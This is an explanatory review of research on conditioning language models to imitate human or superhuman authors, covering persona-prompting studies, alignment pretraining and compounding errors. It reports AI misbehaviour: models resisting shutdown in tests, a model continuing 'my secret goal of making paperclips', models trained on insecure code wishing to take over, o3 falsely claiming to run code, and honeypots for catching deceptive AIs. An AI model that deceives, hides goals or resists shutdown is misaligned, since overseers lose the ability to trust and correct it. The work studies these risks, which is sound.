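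Even if all the proofs were correct, Alice might not be human. Suppose the model's prior odds are a million to one that she is human rather than a superhuman AI. Suppose also that the best human would have a 10% chance of solving each open problem, while the AI would solve each with certainty. Each solution then makes the AI ten times as likely relative to the human. After six solutions the odds are even, and after 47 they favour the AI by 10⁴¹ to one. These numbers are invented, and the model might instead attribute the proofs to a large team. But evidence that an author exceeds human ability is generally also evidence that the author isn't human, and the proofs don't show whether the AI is honest.

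Jermyn's main tool against a deceptive Alice is a honeypot, a tempting opportunity to misbehave. The prompt describes a world that does humanity great harm by offering control of its military hardware to any AI that can pass a test no human can. An AI with bad aims should accept, and the user can check whether it did by having the model write what people in that world observe. Alice might find such an offer suspicious, so he also drafts a version in which only one desperate country makes it. He concedes that honeypots won't catch a sufficiently subtle AI, such as one that gently steers human culture for a million years.

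He also describes a way to get superhuman work without a superhuman author. In this prompt, humanity bans research on machine learning capabilities in the year 2000, spends 2% of its income on the alignment problem, and publishes a textbook with the solution in the year 4000. Its authors could be ordinary people building on two thousand years of earlier work. They would be more familiar than a superhuman author, but their world would be much stranger. One reader worried that the most likely explanation for such a world would be an AI that had taken over and was staging it. Another participant asked why that should be more likely than humans behaving oddly.

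### Likely authors and capable authors

Jose (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, analyses a strategy he credits to the pseudonymous writer Janus and explains why a predictive model might be a safer source of superhuman research than an agent trained to achieve goals. The predictive model ranks outcomes by likelihood rather than by how well they serve a goal. For example, a prompt that calls for a lot of paperclips should produce someone who buys them in a shop, because that is more likely than a machine that turns everything into paperclips.

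The same preference makes superhuman work hard to obtain, because the most likely author of a page that claims superhuman ability is an ordinary human. Conditions that rule out this author also move the model further from the ordinary world that made its answers safe. Jose raises a version of this problem when he asks whether conditions that select an unlikely world could bring in deceptive researchers. He thinks good prompts might exclude them, for example by describing a researcher who doubts that anyone lives in a simulation and would therefore be less inclined to plot against the people running one.

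Jose also suggested more modest uses, such as training a model further on alignment research and having it criticise proposals or expand drafts. For these, the model only needs to imitate a competent human expert. He thought they would also be safer, since the weaker models available for them would be less likely to produce a deceptive character powerful enough to be dangerous.

### Expert personas and accuracy

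Jermyn wrote his prompts for an imagined model. Tests on real models have mostly concerned ordinary experts, and the early results seemed encouraging. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, tested Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They asked which answer it would choose if it were a particular kind of expert, and varied the wording using a method from Reynolds and McDonell's 2021 paper on prompt programming. The model did best as an expert in the question's subject, less well as an expert in a related subject, and worse still as an expert in an unrelated one.

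That ranking could arise because the right expert helps or because the wrong one hurts. Salewski and colleagues compared their experts with neutral personas such as "average student", but did not include a control prompt without a persona, as Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Principled Personas*.

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) compared 162 roles, assigned with prompts such as "You are a lawyer", against a control prompt with no role. The researchers tested models from four families on 2,410 MMLU questions. None of the roles significantly improved accuracy, and some reduced it. Accuracy did improve when the researchers picked the best role for each question with hindsight, but with 162 attempts at a four-option question, some role will often be right by luck. Their methods for predicting the best role often did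 no better than choosing one at random.

In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave 162 personas to seven models and found that the results varied more between personas than between 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant", so the models were not simply ignoring their roles.

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues found better evidence that personas can help. They tested nine post-trained models on 21,575 questions in 27 tasks. Broad labels such as "expert in math" made no significant difference overall, but narrower ones, which another model wrote for each question, improved accuracy. With moderately narrow labels, Llama-3.1-70B improved significantly on 37% of tasks and got significantly worse on none. With the narrowest labels, however, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on. Across all models, each step towards a narrower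 label added an average of 0.8 percentage points to accuracy.

Some of this gain may have little to do with expertise. Naming an expert in "properties of the ceiling function" strongly hints at which mathematics the question requires, and a line that named only the topic might have helped as much. Giving the model irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, often lowered accuracy, in the worst case by almost 30 points. Accuracy mostly rose with the persona's level of education, but the graduate-level persona, the highest tested, did not fit this trend.

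### Sounding like an expert

An expert persona can make an answer look better without making it more accurate. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, studied 12 personas in six models. On MMLU, a short expert persona lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one to 66.3%. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that another language model marks out of ten, long personas raised scores in five of eight categories. The largest gains were 0.65 points for extracting information from text and 0.60 for science and engineering. Coding scores fell by 0.65.

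Their examples show how an expert persona can improve an email but lead to a mistake in math. With no persona, a model wrote a plain email to a supervisor about a financial report and scored 7. Prompted as a writing expert, it added a subject line, a greeting and a list of points for the supervisor to comment on, and scored 9. Another model was asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3. With no persona, it correctly answered 35/36. Prompted as a mathematics expert, it claimed that nine outcomes total less than 3, when only one does.

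Hu and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. The effect of a persona also depends on the model. In two models trained on the worked reasoning of a stronger one, every persona improved the scores for reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it matched the task. The researchers attribute the improvement to the extra text rather than the expertise.

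A prompt that names a superhuman author might affect style in the same way. It could produce a proof that sounds more confident than the model's usual work but contains more mistakes. A user who can't check the proof would have to judge it mostly by its style.

### Playing a weaker person

Lowering a model's performance seems easier than raising it, although not for every model. Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues tested seven models on 100 mathematics word problems, three times each (*Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, 2025). The models answered as a middle school student weak at mathematics, as one strong at it, and with no persona. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the prompt described the student but gave no example of the student's work.

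| Model | Weak student | No persona | Strong student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3 | 75.0 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.3 | 91.6 | 94.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.0 | 76.7 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.0 | 96.6 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4o | 79.3 | 97.6 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0 | 99.0 | 97.7 |
| o1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.3 |

Prompting a model to answer as a strong student never raised its score by more than 3 points, or three questions out of 100, though several models had almost no room to improve. Adding an example of the student's work raised the largest gain to 5.6 points, for the smallest model. Even that gain may not be due to the persona, because the prompt also asked for detailed explanations, and working through a problem can itself improve the answer.

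The weak-student persona lowered scores by up to 28.7 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 27% when the researchers had it revise its answers to fit the persona better. OpenAI's o1 stayed at 99% throughout. Its reasoning read very differently when it played a weak student than when it played a strong one, so the persona changed its style but not its answers.

In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations. In one task, a boy puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The simulated child has to say where the boy will look for it. Most real children get this wrong at three but right once they are over four. The models generally gave more correct answers and used more complex language when they played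 older children, but on this task GPT-4 was often correct even when playing a one-year-old.

More recent models can be much worse at playing children. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils on 750 reading questions. The comparison pupils answered 68.7% correctly on average. GPT-5.4, told to answer as a typical fifth-grader who might make mistakes, scored 97.4%, and Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 98.5%. Random guessing scored 37.8%, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was. Limiting how much of each text the models could use in their answers made them more realistic.

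The prompt may have contributed to these scores. If 69% of pupils get each question right, the typical answer to every question is the correct one, and a model that always gives the typical answer scores 100%. A good imitator would instead vary its answers and get about 31% of them wrong. Real questions differ in difficulty, so this is probably only part of the explanation.

### Why assistants are a poor test

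All these language models had gone through post-training, which teaches a model to answer well no matter who is asking. They are therefore a poor test of whether naming an expert improves a base model's answers.

Suppose people who write about some topic get a certain fact right 60% of the time, and professors get it right 90% of the time. A base model that imitates them accurately will be right 60% of the time with no author named and 90% of the time when the prompt names a professor. A post-trained model that has learned the fact may already be right 95% of the time. Naming a professor can't improve its accuracy much, and may reduce it if the model imitates professors' mistakes. Finding no effect in a post-trained model therefore doesn't rule out a large effect in a base model. The effect in a base model could also be small when the prompt is a neatly formatted exam question, since that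 format already suggests a textbook with correct answers.

Post-training might also explain why some models are bad at playing weaker people. Milička and colleagues tentatively attribute GPT-4's excess accuracy to it, and suggest that a base model might simulate such people more faithfully. GPT-4 was also a stronger model than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so their comparison can't isolate the cause.

The chess networks described earlier are closer to pure imitators, and both played better when researchers told or steered them to play like strong players. But those tests only covered skill within the human range.

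None of the persona experiments tested a superhuman author. Researchers could test one by giving a base model hard questions with checkable answers and crediting the answers to an average student, an expert, the best human in the field or a superhuman author. They would need control prompts of the same length, because irrelevant text can greatly affect accuracy. If the model treats extravagant credits as fiction, accuracy should rise up to the expert or the best human and then fall. If it extrapolates ability, accuracy should keep rising until it reaches the limit of the model's own competence.

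Milička and colleagues worry that future models' superhuman knowledge will stay hidden because their prompts call for human characters. Users would then have a practical reason to ask for a superhuman author, since a faithful imitation of a human expert would leave out anything the expert didn't know.

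## Text attributed to an AI author

When a prompt credits its text to an AI, a perfect prediction reproduces whatever the AI would write, including things no human would. By contrast, a paper from 2050 or a superhuman proof could still have a human author, so a perfect prediction of either could be a prediction of a person.

### Accurate prediction of a machine

The mixture account takes a simple form when the author is either a human or an AI. Let $w$ be the probability that an AI wrote the context $x$, and let $h(y\mid x)$ and $a(y\mid x)$ be the probabilities that a human and an AI author would continue with $y$. A perfect predictor gives

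$$p(y\mid x)=(1-w)\,h(y\mid x)+w\,a(y\mid x)$$

Suppose human authors would never continue the text in a certain way, but AI authors would 2% of the time. If $w$ is 10%, the perfect predictor continues that way once in 500 samples. If the prompt makes it clear that the author is an AI, $w$ is close to 1 and the rate rises to about once in 50.

Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation assumes that a catastrophe would require a large prediction error. This assumption fails for text attributed to an AI author, because the model can predict its training text perfectly and still do things that humans never do.

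The human bound still applies if the AI is a fictional character that a person created. A novelist writes a robot's dialogue, so a model that continues it accurately writes what a novelist would. Text from real AIs may also be close to human text, since most of them learned to write from people. But that depends on how developers trained those AIs, and the argument for imitation doesn't guarantee the same for other AIs.

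### The first assistant prompts

The first assistants built on language models relied on prompts of this kind. Marks and colleagues describe how developers can turn a base model into a simple assistant by giving it the start of a conversation between a user and an "Assistant" and letting it write the Assistant's next reply. In 2021, Askell and colleagues placed fourteen conversations with a helpful Assistant before the new one in the prompt. The training text of the time contained simple chatbots and many fictional robots, but probably very little text by an AI that could do what the Assistant was supposed to do, so the model had to infer the rest of the character.

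In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that developers left this character badly underspecified, and that models filled it in partly from what people wrote about language models. In a comment on the essay, nostalgebraist added that most of today's assistants' noticeable traits come either from early, perhaps thoughtless, human choices or from models filling in missing details. Even the assistant's belief that it is an AI was a choice, though nostalgebraist thinks it was probably the right one because it is honest.

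A language model writing as an AI seems to fill in some of the missing details about that AI with human ones. When asked why humans crave sugar, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues also report that OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and that a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

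Other details seem to come from stories about AI. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", it continued with "making paperclips". This goal is a standard example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged it. The result doesn't show that the model had a secret goal, because the opening already implied one.

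In all these examples, the model could be drawing on text people wrote about themselves or about imagined machines. That changes once AIs have written a noticeable share of the training text.

### AI-written text on the web

Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2023 that the more text AIs write on the internet, the more likely a model will be to attribute any given text to an AI. Suppose AIs wrote 1% of the articles on some topic, and a bland style is four times as common in their articles as in human ones. A bland article then has about a 4% chance of being written by an AI. If AIs wrote 20% of the articles, the chance would be 50%.

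Hubinger and colleagues report an early sign of this. They gave a GPT-3.5 model the title "The future of AI", and it produced a few general paragraphs about jobs and misuse that advised readers to stay informed. When they added the words "This article was written by" at the end, the model continued with "an AI writer". They took this to mean that, by the end of the sample, the model was predicting an AI as the most likely author. When they placed the same words directly after the title, it continued with "Sophia". The prediction may have changed because of the text the model had generated, or because of the byline's position. Sophia is also the name of a well-known robot, so even the byline placed directly after the title may not have named a human.

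The sample is weak evidence about base models. OpenAI had trained this model to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI. The researchers could reproduce the sample on the same day but not later, although they had set the model to always choose the most likely token. They suspected that the model had changed.

More recent examples suggest that even a post-trained model does not attribute everything it reads to an AI. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation format. It wrote the rest of a programming file in which those words might have appeared, rather than a poem. Without the format, the context no longer specified an Assistant, so the model continued the text much as a base model would.

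### Harmful AIs that do not exist yet

A model may start predicting text by a harmful superintelligent AI before anyone has built one. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a good predictor should always assign some probability that such an AI has already written part of its training data or will do so in the future. Text that humans are unlikely to write, such as a full solution to the alignment problem, should usually raise that probability.

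Suppose the model puts the probability that a harmful superintelligence already exists at one in a million, the probability that such an AI would publish a supposed solution this year at one in 20, and the probability that humans will solve the problem this year at one in 100 million. If a page containing a solution must have come from one of these two sources, the model should favour the AI by five to one. These numbers are invented, and they leave out parody and honest mistakes, which would usually be far more likely. An ordinary page, of the kind people write all the time, would barely change the initial one in a million. A model can therefore predict text from a superintelligence before one exists, but such predictions may be extremely rare unless a user asks for something people almost never produce.

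A superintelligent AI could publish alignment research in order to manipulate anyone who read it, including people who read only a predictive model's guess at what it would say. The model would not reproduce the AI's words exactly, but Hubinger and colleagues think its best guess could still be dangerous.

Making that guess also doesn't require a superintelligent model. It requires only an understanding that harmful AIs could exist and of what they might try to do, which people already have. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to an alignment researcher who tries to do exactly what a harmful superintelligence would do. Trusting that researcher's advice would be unwise, even though the researcher has only human ability, and hundreds of such researchers could be a serious threat.

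Repeated sampling increases the risk when replies are independent. If each reply has a one in 1,000 chance of imitating a harmful AI, a user who draws 1,000 replies has a 63% chance of getting at least one that does. More samples add little risk if the model already assigns a probability near zero or one to a harmful AI author and only the user is unsure which, because either nearly all of the replies will imitate an AI or nearly none will. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer many similar prompts to a single long project that feeds each answer into the next prompt, since every extra step makes the whole history less likely to have come from humans.

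They also consider accepting that the author may be harmful and making its output safe to use, for example by allowing only proofs that a computer can check. They expect this to fail because hardly anything people want from a powerful AI can be formally verified, and the checking system may have flaws. For planning purposes, they assume that reading a prediction of what a harmful superintelligence would write is always fatal. This assumption is cautious, but much too strong for a model whose only examples of such an AI are stock villains from science fiction.

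### Varying what the training text says about AI

If models learn how an AI behaves from what people write about AI, changing that text should change how the models behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text and longer documents.

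One model was trained on the ordinary text. For a second, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. The list flagged 9.3% of the web text, but it selected text by subject, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the text AIs wrote. The other two models were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set, AIs in high-stakes situations chose harmful actions, while in the other they chose safe ones and the text explained why they had rejected the alternative.

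The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it share the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Of these questions, 2,671 were based on articles and other online material, and the synthetic documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 were based on textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

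| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about safe AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers presented the answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score 50%. The 45% for ordinary text is therefore closer to indifference than to a preference for harm. The documents about harmful AIs had only a small effect, which disappeared on the textbook questions. The safe documents had a much larger effect that carried over to questions without matching documents. However, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so this is a limited test of generalisation.

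The result matters for the ceiling argument because the models in the first and last rows were trained on almost the same record of human behaviour. Adding text about AIs, at about 1% of the training data, cut the rate of harmful choices by four-fifths. Human precedent evidently left much of an AI's behaviour undetermined, and a few billion tokens of invented examples could determine it.

Some of the difference survived post-training. All four models received the same supervised and preference training, which included examples of safe behaviour. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on safe examples. The model trained on extra documents about harmful AIs also did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and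 colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. However, some ways of adding the harmful documents led to a lasting increase in harmful choices.

Developers may be able to wait until late in base training to add the safe examples. When the researchers used them only in the last 1% of base training, the post-trained model chose harmful actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples appeared throughout. The added examples lowered the post-trained models' average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

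Tice and colleagues trained each variant only once, did not use reinforcement learning, and tested single choices instead of long tasks. A model that picks the safe action from a list may not take it when nobody lists the options. The experiment is good evidence that text about AI affects what a small model predicts an AI will do, but much weaker evidence about how a large agent would behave.

### Whether people should write differently about AI

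In 2025, before these results, Evan Hubinger agreed with nearly all of nostalgebraist's essay but disputed that discussing possible future alignment problems has a substantial effect. The small effect of the added harmful documents somewhat supports his view, but the lower rates after filtering count against it.

Another reader of nostalgebraist's essay pointed out that many characters, including deceptive ones, would behave well throughout post-training. On this view, text about harmful AIs mainly affects which of those characters the model ends up with. If so, a test of ordinary behaviour after post-training could miss the effect.

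Nostalgebraist proposes describing good AIs in as much detail as writers already describe bad ones. This doesn't require people to stop discussing the risks of AI, which they could hardly do. The results from Tice and colleagues fit this advice, since adding safe examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Whether developers should instead remove text that AIs wrote is a separate question.

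### Giving the AI a human character

The case for optimism is that developers can choose which AI a model predicts, and can build it from human traits. Hubinger and colleagues consider doing this with a prompt that describes a world where leading developers build AI by a method the user trusts. A superhuman document might then come from a safe AI. But the user has to know which method deserves that trust, and someone who already knew could build the safe AI directly instead of asking a model to predict it.

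Describing a character requires less knowledge than describing a safe method. nostalgebraist wants developers to write the assistant as a complete person, the way good fiction would, so that its helpfulness follows from who it is. Anthropic has published a constitution, a long description of the character it wants Claude to have. Marks and colleagues present this partly as an attempt to create a new kind of AI character that post-training can bring out.

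Marks and colleagues give several reasons to expect such a character to stay human-like. Pretraining already teaches a model to represent people with goals, beliefs and feelings, and post-training mostly rewards replies that a helpful, knowledgeable person might give. Adapting an existing character is probably easier for the network than learning a new kind of agent from scratch. They also cite supporting work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' internal states that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant, such as helpful professionals.

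One reader of nostalgebraist's essay proposed a test of how much it matters that a model's character is invented. Developers would train one model to act consistently with everything a real person, such as Abraham Lincoln, had written, and could then train another on an invented AI character. Problems that appeared only in the second model might mean that the invented character was incoherent. Training on a real person's writing would give the assistant some human precedent, but the reader conceded that Lincoln may not have written enough, and that it would be dishonest to leave a model unaware that it was an AI.

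A human-like character can be unsafe, since many people would resist being switched off and some would resent doing unpaid work they had never agreed to. Marks and colleagues want an assistant to be comfortable with being shut down or modified, having no lasting memory, and cooperating with many copies of itself. Few humans or fictional characters have such traits, so developers may have to supply examples. As they supply more, the assistant's safety depends less on its resemblance to people.

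A carefully written character can also change unexpectedly. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which models trained to write insecure code then expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world. Their explanation is that the model infers what sort of character would write such code. The same training did not have this broad effect when the user's request explicitly asked for insecure code. Tice and colleagues found that their examples of safe AIs did not prevent such changes.

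### Doubts about stronger systems

The optimistic view depends on post-training mainly selecting a character the model has already learned. Marks and colleagues expect this to become less true if developers do much more post-training. Game-playing networks have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning without any human games, so training can produce capable agents that are not based on human characters. A language model might develop similar abilities alongside its Assistant character, especially if developers train it on tasks far from human experience, such as running hundreds of factories at once.

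The change could also be small and hard to notice. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch to whichever character each user finds most interesting. Each character would behave like a person, and none would have to want the user's attention, but the system as a whole would pursue it. A researcher who studied only one character would miss this.

Some evidence already suggests that post-training does more than choose a character. In one test by Marks and colleagues, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they will give it an easy probability problem if a coin lands heads and ask it to help poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The researchers had the model finish the user's message, including the result of the toss. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. A faithful imitator of the user would have no reason to favour the result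 the Assistant preferred. Across 50 versions of the test, the post-trained model consistently favoured that result, while its base model usually gave each result about half the probability. One possible explanation is that the Assistant's preferences had influenced the model's predictions of other people, and another is that the network had acquired preferences of its own.

A reader of nostalgebraist's essay raised a related doubt, pointing out that assistants sometimes resist shutdown in tests, although when asked they say they wouldn't. The character that governs a model's actions may therefore differ from the one it describes. It is unclear whether developers could remove this difference by specifying the character better.

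Marks and colleagues did not find their account less useful during 2025, when developers substantially scaled up post-training, but this is an impression, not a measurement. They also note that text about earlier chatbots seems to influence how new assistants behave, and that later generations could build on it. The training text would then contain plenty of precedent for an AI author, but more and more of it would come from other AIs.

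## When the model's own output becomes the context

Even an ordinary prompt can lead to a context with no human precedent. Suppose a user asks a base model to continue a letter about a phone bill. Each token the model generates joins the context, so by the third page it is continuing a letter it mostly wrote itself, whereas during training the text before each token nearly always came from a human. If the model wrote an odd sentence on the first page, it now has to predict what a person would write after that sentence, though perhaps no person ever wrote anything like it.

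### How errors compound

The same thing happens to a program that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. The recordings mostly show the car in the middle of the road. One small error takes the car to the edge, where the program has few examples to follow and is more likely to make another error. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total error can grow with the square of the length of the task.

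Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the imitator makes a mistake in a situation the demonstrator would reach, and let $T$ be the number of steps, each of which costs at most 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the limit on the imitator's total cost $J(\hat\pi)$ as

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

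where $J(\pi^*)$ is the demonstrator's cost. The chance of leaving the demonstrator's path at some point is at most $T\epsilon$, and doing so can spoil at most $T$ steps.

With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, the imitator would average 0.1 mistakes per run if each mistake affected only its own step. The bound allows 10. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which errors do build up this way, and its formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes for these values. Doubling the length to 200 steps raises that to 17.7, almost four times as many. At 1,000 steps, a page or two of text, the bound allows every step to be wrong.

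Errors do less damage when the demonstrator could recover from them. If a mistake adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the demonstrator takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. With $u=5$, this bound is 0.5 in the example. However, $\epsilon$ must now be the error rate in situations the imitator reaches, and ordinary training doesn't control that rate. Writers recover easily from a typo, and the training text shows many of them doing so. A false step in a proof is worse, because every later line may depend on it.

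*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) shows that imitators can avoid quadratic growth in error if they know in advance how each action changes the situation. Text meets this condition because each token is added to the context, but the paper's analysis depends on the number of possible situations, which is astronomically large for text.

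### Drift in base models

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured how far base models drift. They gave models with up to 72 billion parameters the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a solution to a programming problem, and let them generate up to 1,024 more. They then compared the average −log *p* over the tokens humans had written with the average over the tokens the model generated, which is called the entropy. The two averages should match for an accurate imitator.

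The average stayed level or fell slightly over a passage of human text, but kept rising over the models' own text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already studied this effect in GPT-2, and the models that Cao and colleagues tested were up to hundreds of times larger. For prose, increasing model size hardly helped. They calculate that, at a typical trend for prose, reducing the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much training data. At the trend they found for code, it would take about two thousand times as much.

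Their explanation is that a model sometimes generates a token it saw only once in training, and must then continue from a context it has learned little about. In a simplified version, the chance of derailing at each step is proportional to $m^{1/\alpha-1}$, where $m$ is the number of training tokens and $\alpha$ measures how quickly frequencies fall from common tokens to rare ones. For code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5, so ten times as much data roughly halves the chance. For prose, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so more data barely reduces the chance, because a larger collection always brings new rare items.

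This is direct evidence that ordinary prompts lead base models away from human text within a few pages. But the drift is towards randomness, and text that is too random reads as incoherent, which is much less worrying than a plan that no human could devise.

Assistants can write long, coherent answers partly because instruction tuning lowers their entropy. Cao and colleagues found that it also makes them worse at predicting human text, and that the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy. Sampling methods that discard unlikely tokens also make the imitation less accurate. Developers have therefore made long outputs more stable by giving up some of that accuracy.

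### Taking its own words as evidence

A perfect predictor would make no errors to compound, but it could still go wrong by treating its own actions as evidence. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* and illustrate it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

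Before the expert acts, the model correctly gives each box a 50% chance of holding the prize. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts with certainty that the prize is there, and it is always right. When the model has to act in the expert's place, it picks a box at random, say box 1, and adds that choice to its context. It then predicts with the same certainty that the prize is there, although the true chance is 50%. The table shows the probability that the prize is in box 1.

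| Context | Choice treated as the expert's | Choice treated as the model's own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any choice | 50% | 50% |
| After choosing box 1 | 100% | 50% |
| After finding a frog in box 1 | Undefined, 0/0 | 0% |

The last row follows from their formulas. No expert ever found a frog, so the model has reached an unprecedented context in two steps from an ordinary start. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, it can't even infer that the prize is in the other box.

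The right-hand column treats the choice as an intervention, written $do(a)$. The expert's choice $a$ depended on the location of the prize, $\theta$, but the model's choice did not, so

$$P(\theta\mid do(a))=P(\theta)$$

The model would guess at the hidden facts, act as the expert would if the guess were right, and revise the guess based only on what happens. Ortega and colleagues say that this method converges to the expert's behaviour under broad conditions, but it requires knowing which hidden facts influenced the expert.

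Self-delusion does no harm when a perfect predictor writes a whole document alone. Multiplying its next-token probabilities gives the probability of the document, so it produces each kind of human document as often as people do. Self-delusion can do harm when the text has to fit something outside the model, such as a user's reply or the facts. A doctor who writes that a scan shows a fracture has usually seen the scan. A model imitating the doctor may write the same sentence without any scan, then recommend treatment as though the fracture had been confirmed.

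The problem also disappears if the context contains everything the expert knew. This is possible when the task is to summarise a report, but not when it is to write a proof as a superhuman mathematician would, because the user lacks the mathematician's extra knowledge.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A person who has made several mistakes in a calculation will probably make more. An imitator that makes a few mistakes by chance may therefore start to predict what a careless author would write, much as Karvonen's chess network seemed to predict weak play after random moves.

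*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the term "self-conditioning" for the tendency of a model's past errors to cause new ones. Models had to look up numbers and keep a running total over many turns. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), accuracy per step declined, and larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning. Letting the models reason before each answer removed the effect. Asking them to check their own work did not fully remove it, but showing Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns improved its performance significantly. This works only for tasks that don't depend on older turns.

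Models can do simple tasks reliably over long runs. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, they kept an accurate count when each step only added one. The paper also cites a 2025 finding by Laban and colleagues that models do not recover after taking a wrong turn in open conversation. Most of this evidence comes from post-trained models on narrow tasks, so we can learn less about imitation from it than from the entropy measurements.

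The model's output can also reveal that the author is an AI, even if each paragraph differs only slightly from human writing. As an invented example, suppose a base model starts with a 1% probability that an AI wrote its context, and an AI would be 1.2 times as likely as a human to write each paragraph the model adds. The probability rises to 28% after 20 paragraphs and 94% after 40.

If the model concludes that it is the AI writing the text, the prediction task no longer constrains what it writes, because any continuation it produces is a correct prediction. Hubinger and colleagues say it would then be very hard to guarantee anything about the model's behaviour. They think a model should reach this conclusion only if it is better at recognising its own text than at making that text indistinguishable from human writing, a condition they consider likely to hold.

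### A year of research overnight

These problems are more serious in long projects. Wyeth hopes to get a superhuman researcher by running a model of a person for much longer than the person could work, and the simplest way to do that is to feed each output into the next prompt.

Hubinger and colleagues object that this makes the context steadily harder to explain as human work. Suppose a model predicts a year of research, and the user puts the result into a new prompt with today's date. The prompt now implies that people did a year of research overnight, which is very unlikely. Each further round adds another year of work under the same date, which compounds the improbability.

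Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in a million to a superintelligent AI already existing and faking whatever the user puts in the prompt, and a 1 in 100 chance to each overnight year of research having an ordinary explanation, such as a secret project. The AI could fake four years of work as easily as one, so its probability does not fall with each round. After three rounds, the two explanations are equally likely, and after four, the AI is a hundred times as likely.

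The improbability has a limit because the model should eventually infer, correctly, that a predictive model like itself wrote the research. Hubinger and colleagues still consider this dangerous because the model may not expect such a predictor to be safe. They add that a model inclined to plan could choose early outputs that make later ones easier to predict.

The user could avoid the overnight jump by moving the date forward a year each round. But then the model has to predict the future, including any AIs that might exist by then. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer many short parallel runs, although these can't replace research in which each result depends on the previous one.

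They accept some serial use because they think models will have to reason in steps to be competitive. Reasoning in steps divides a hard prediction into easier ones and suggests a competent author, and people often write out their working too. The user still has to know whose reasoning the model is predicting at each step, and human ways of dividing a problem may not suit a model's abilities. Asking the model to predict a person with its own strengths and weaknesses would make it more likely to predict an AI author.

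### Researchers who restart each day

One reply to Wentworth's argument about 2050 is to keep the date almost fixed. The model simulates a researcher who relives the same day repeatedly, with no memory of earlier rounds but a written record of all the work done in them. A decade of work then takes 3,650 simulated days, and the model never has to predict what the world will be like in ten years.

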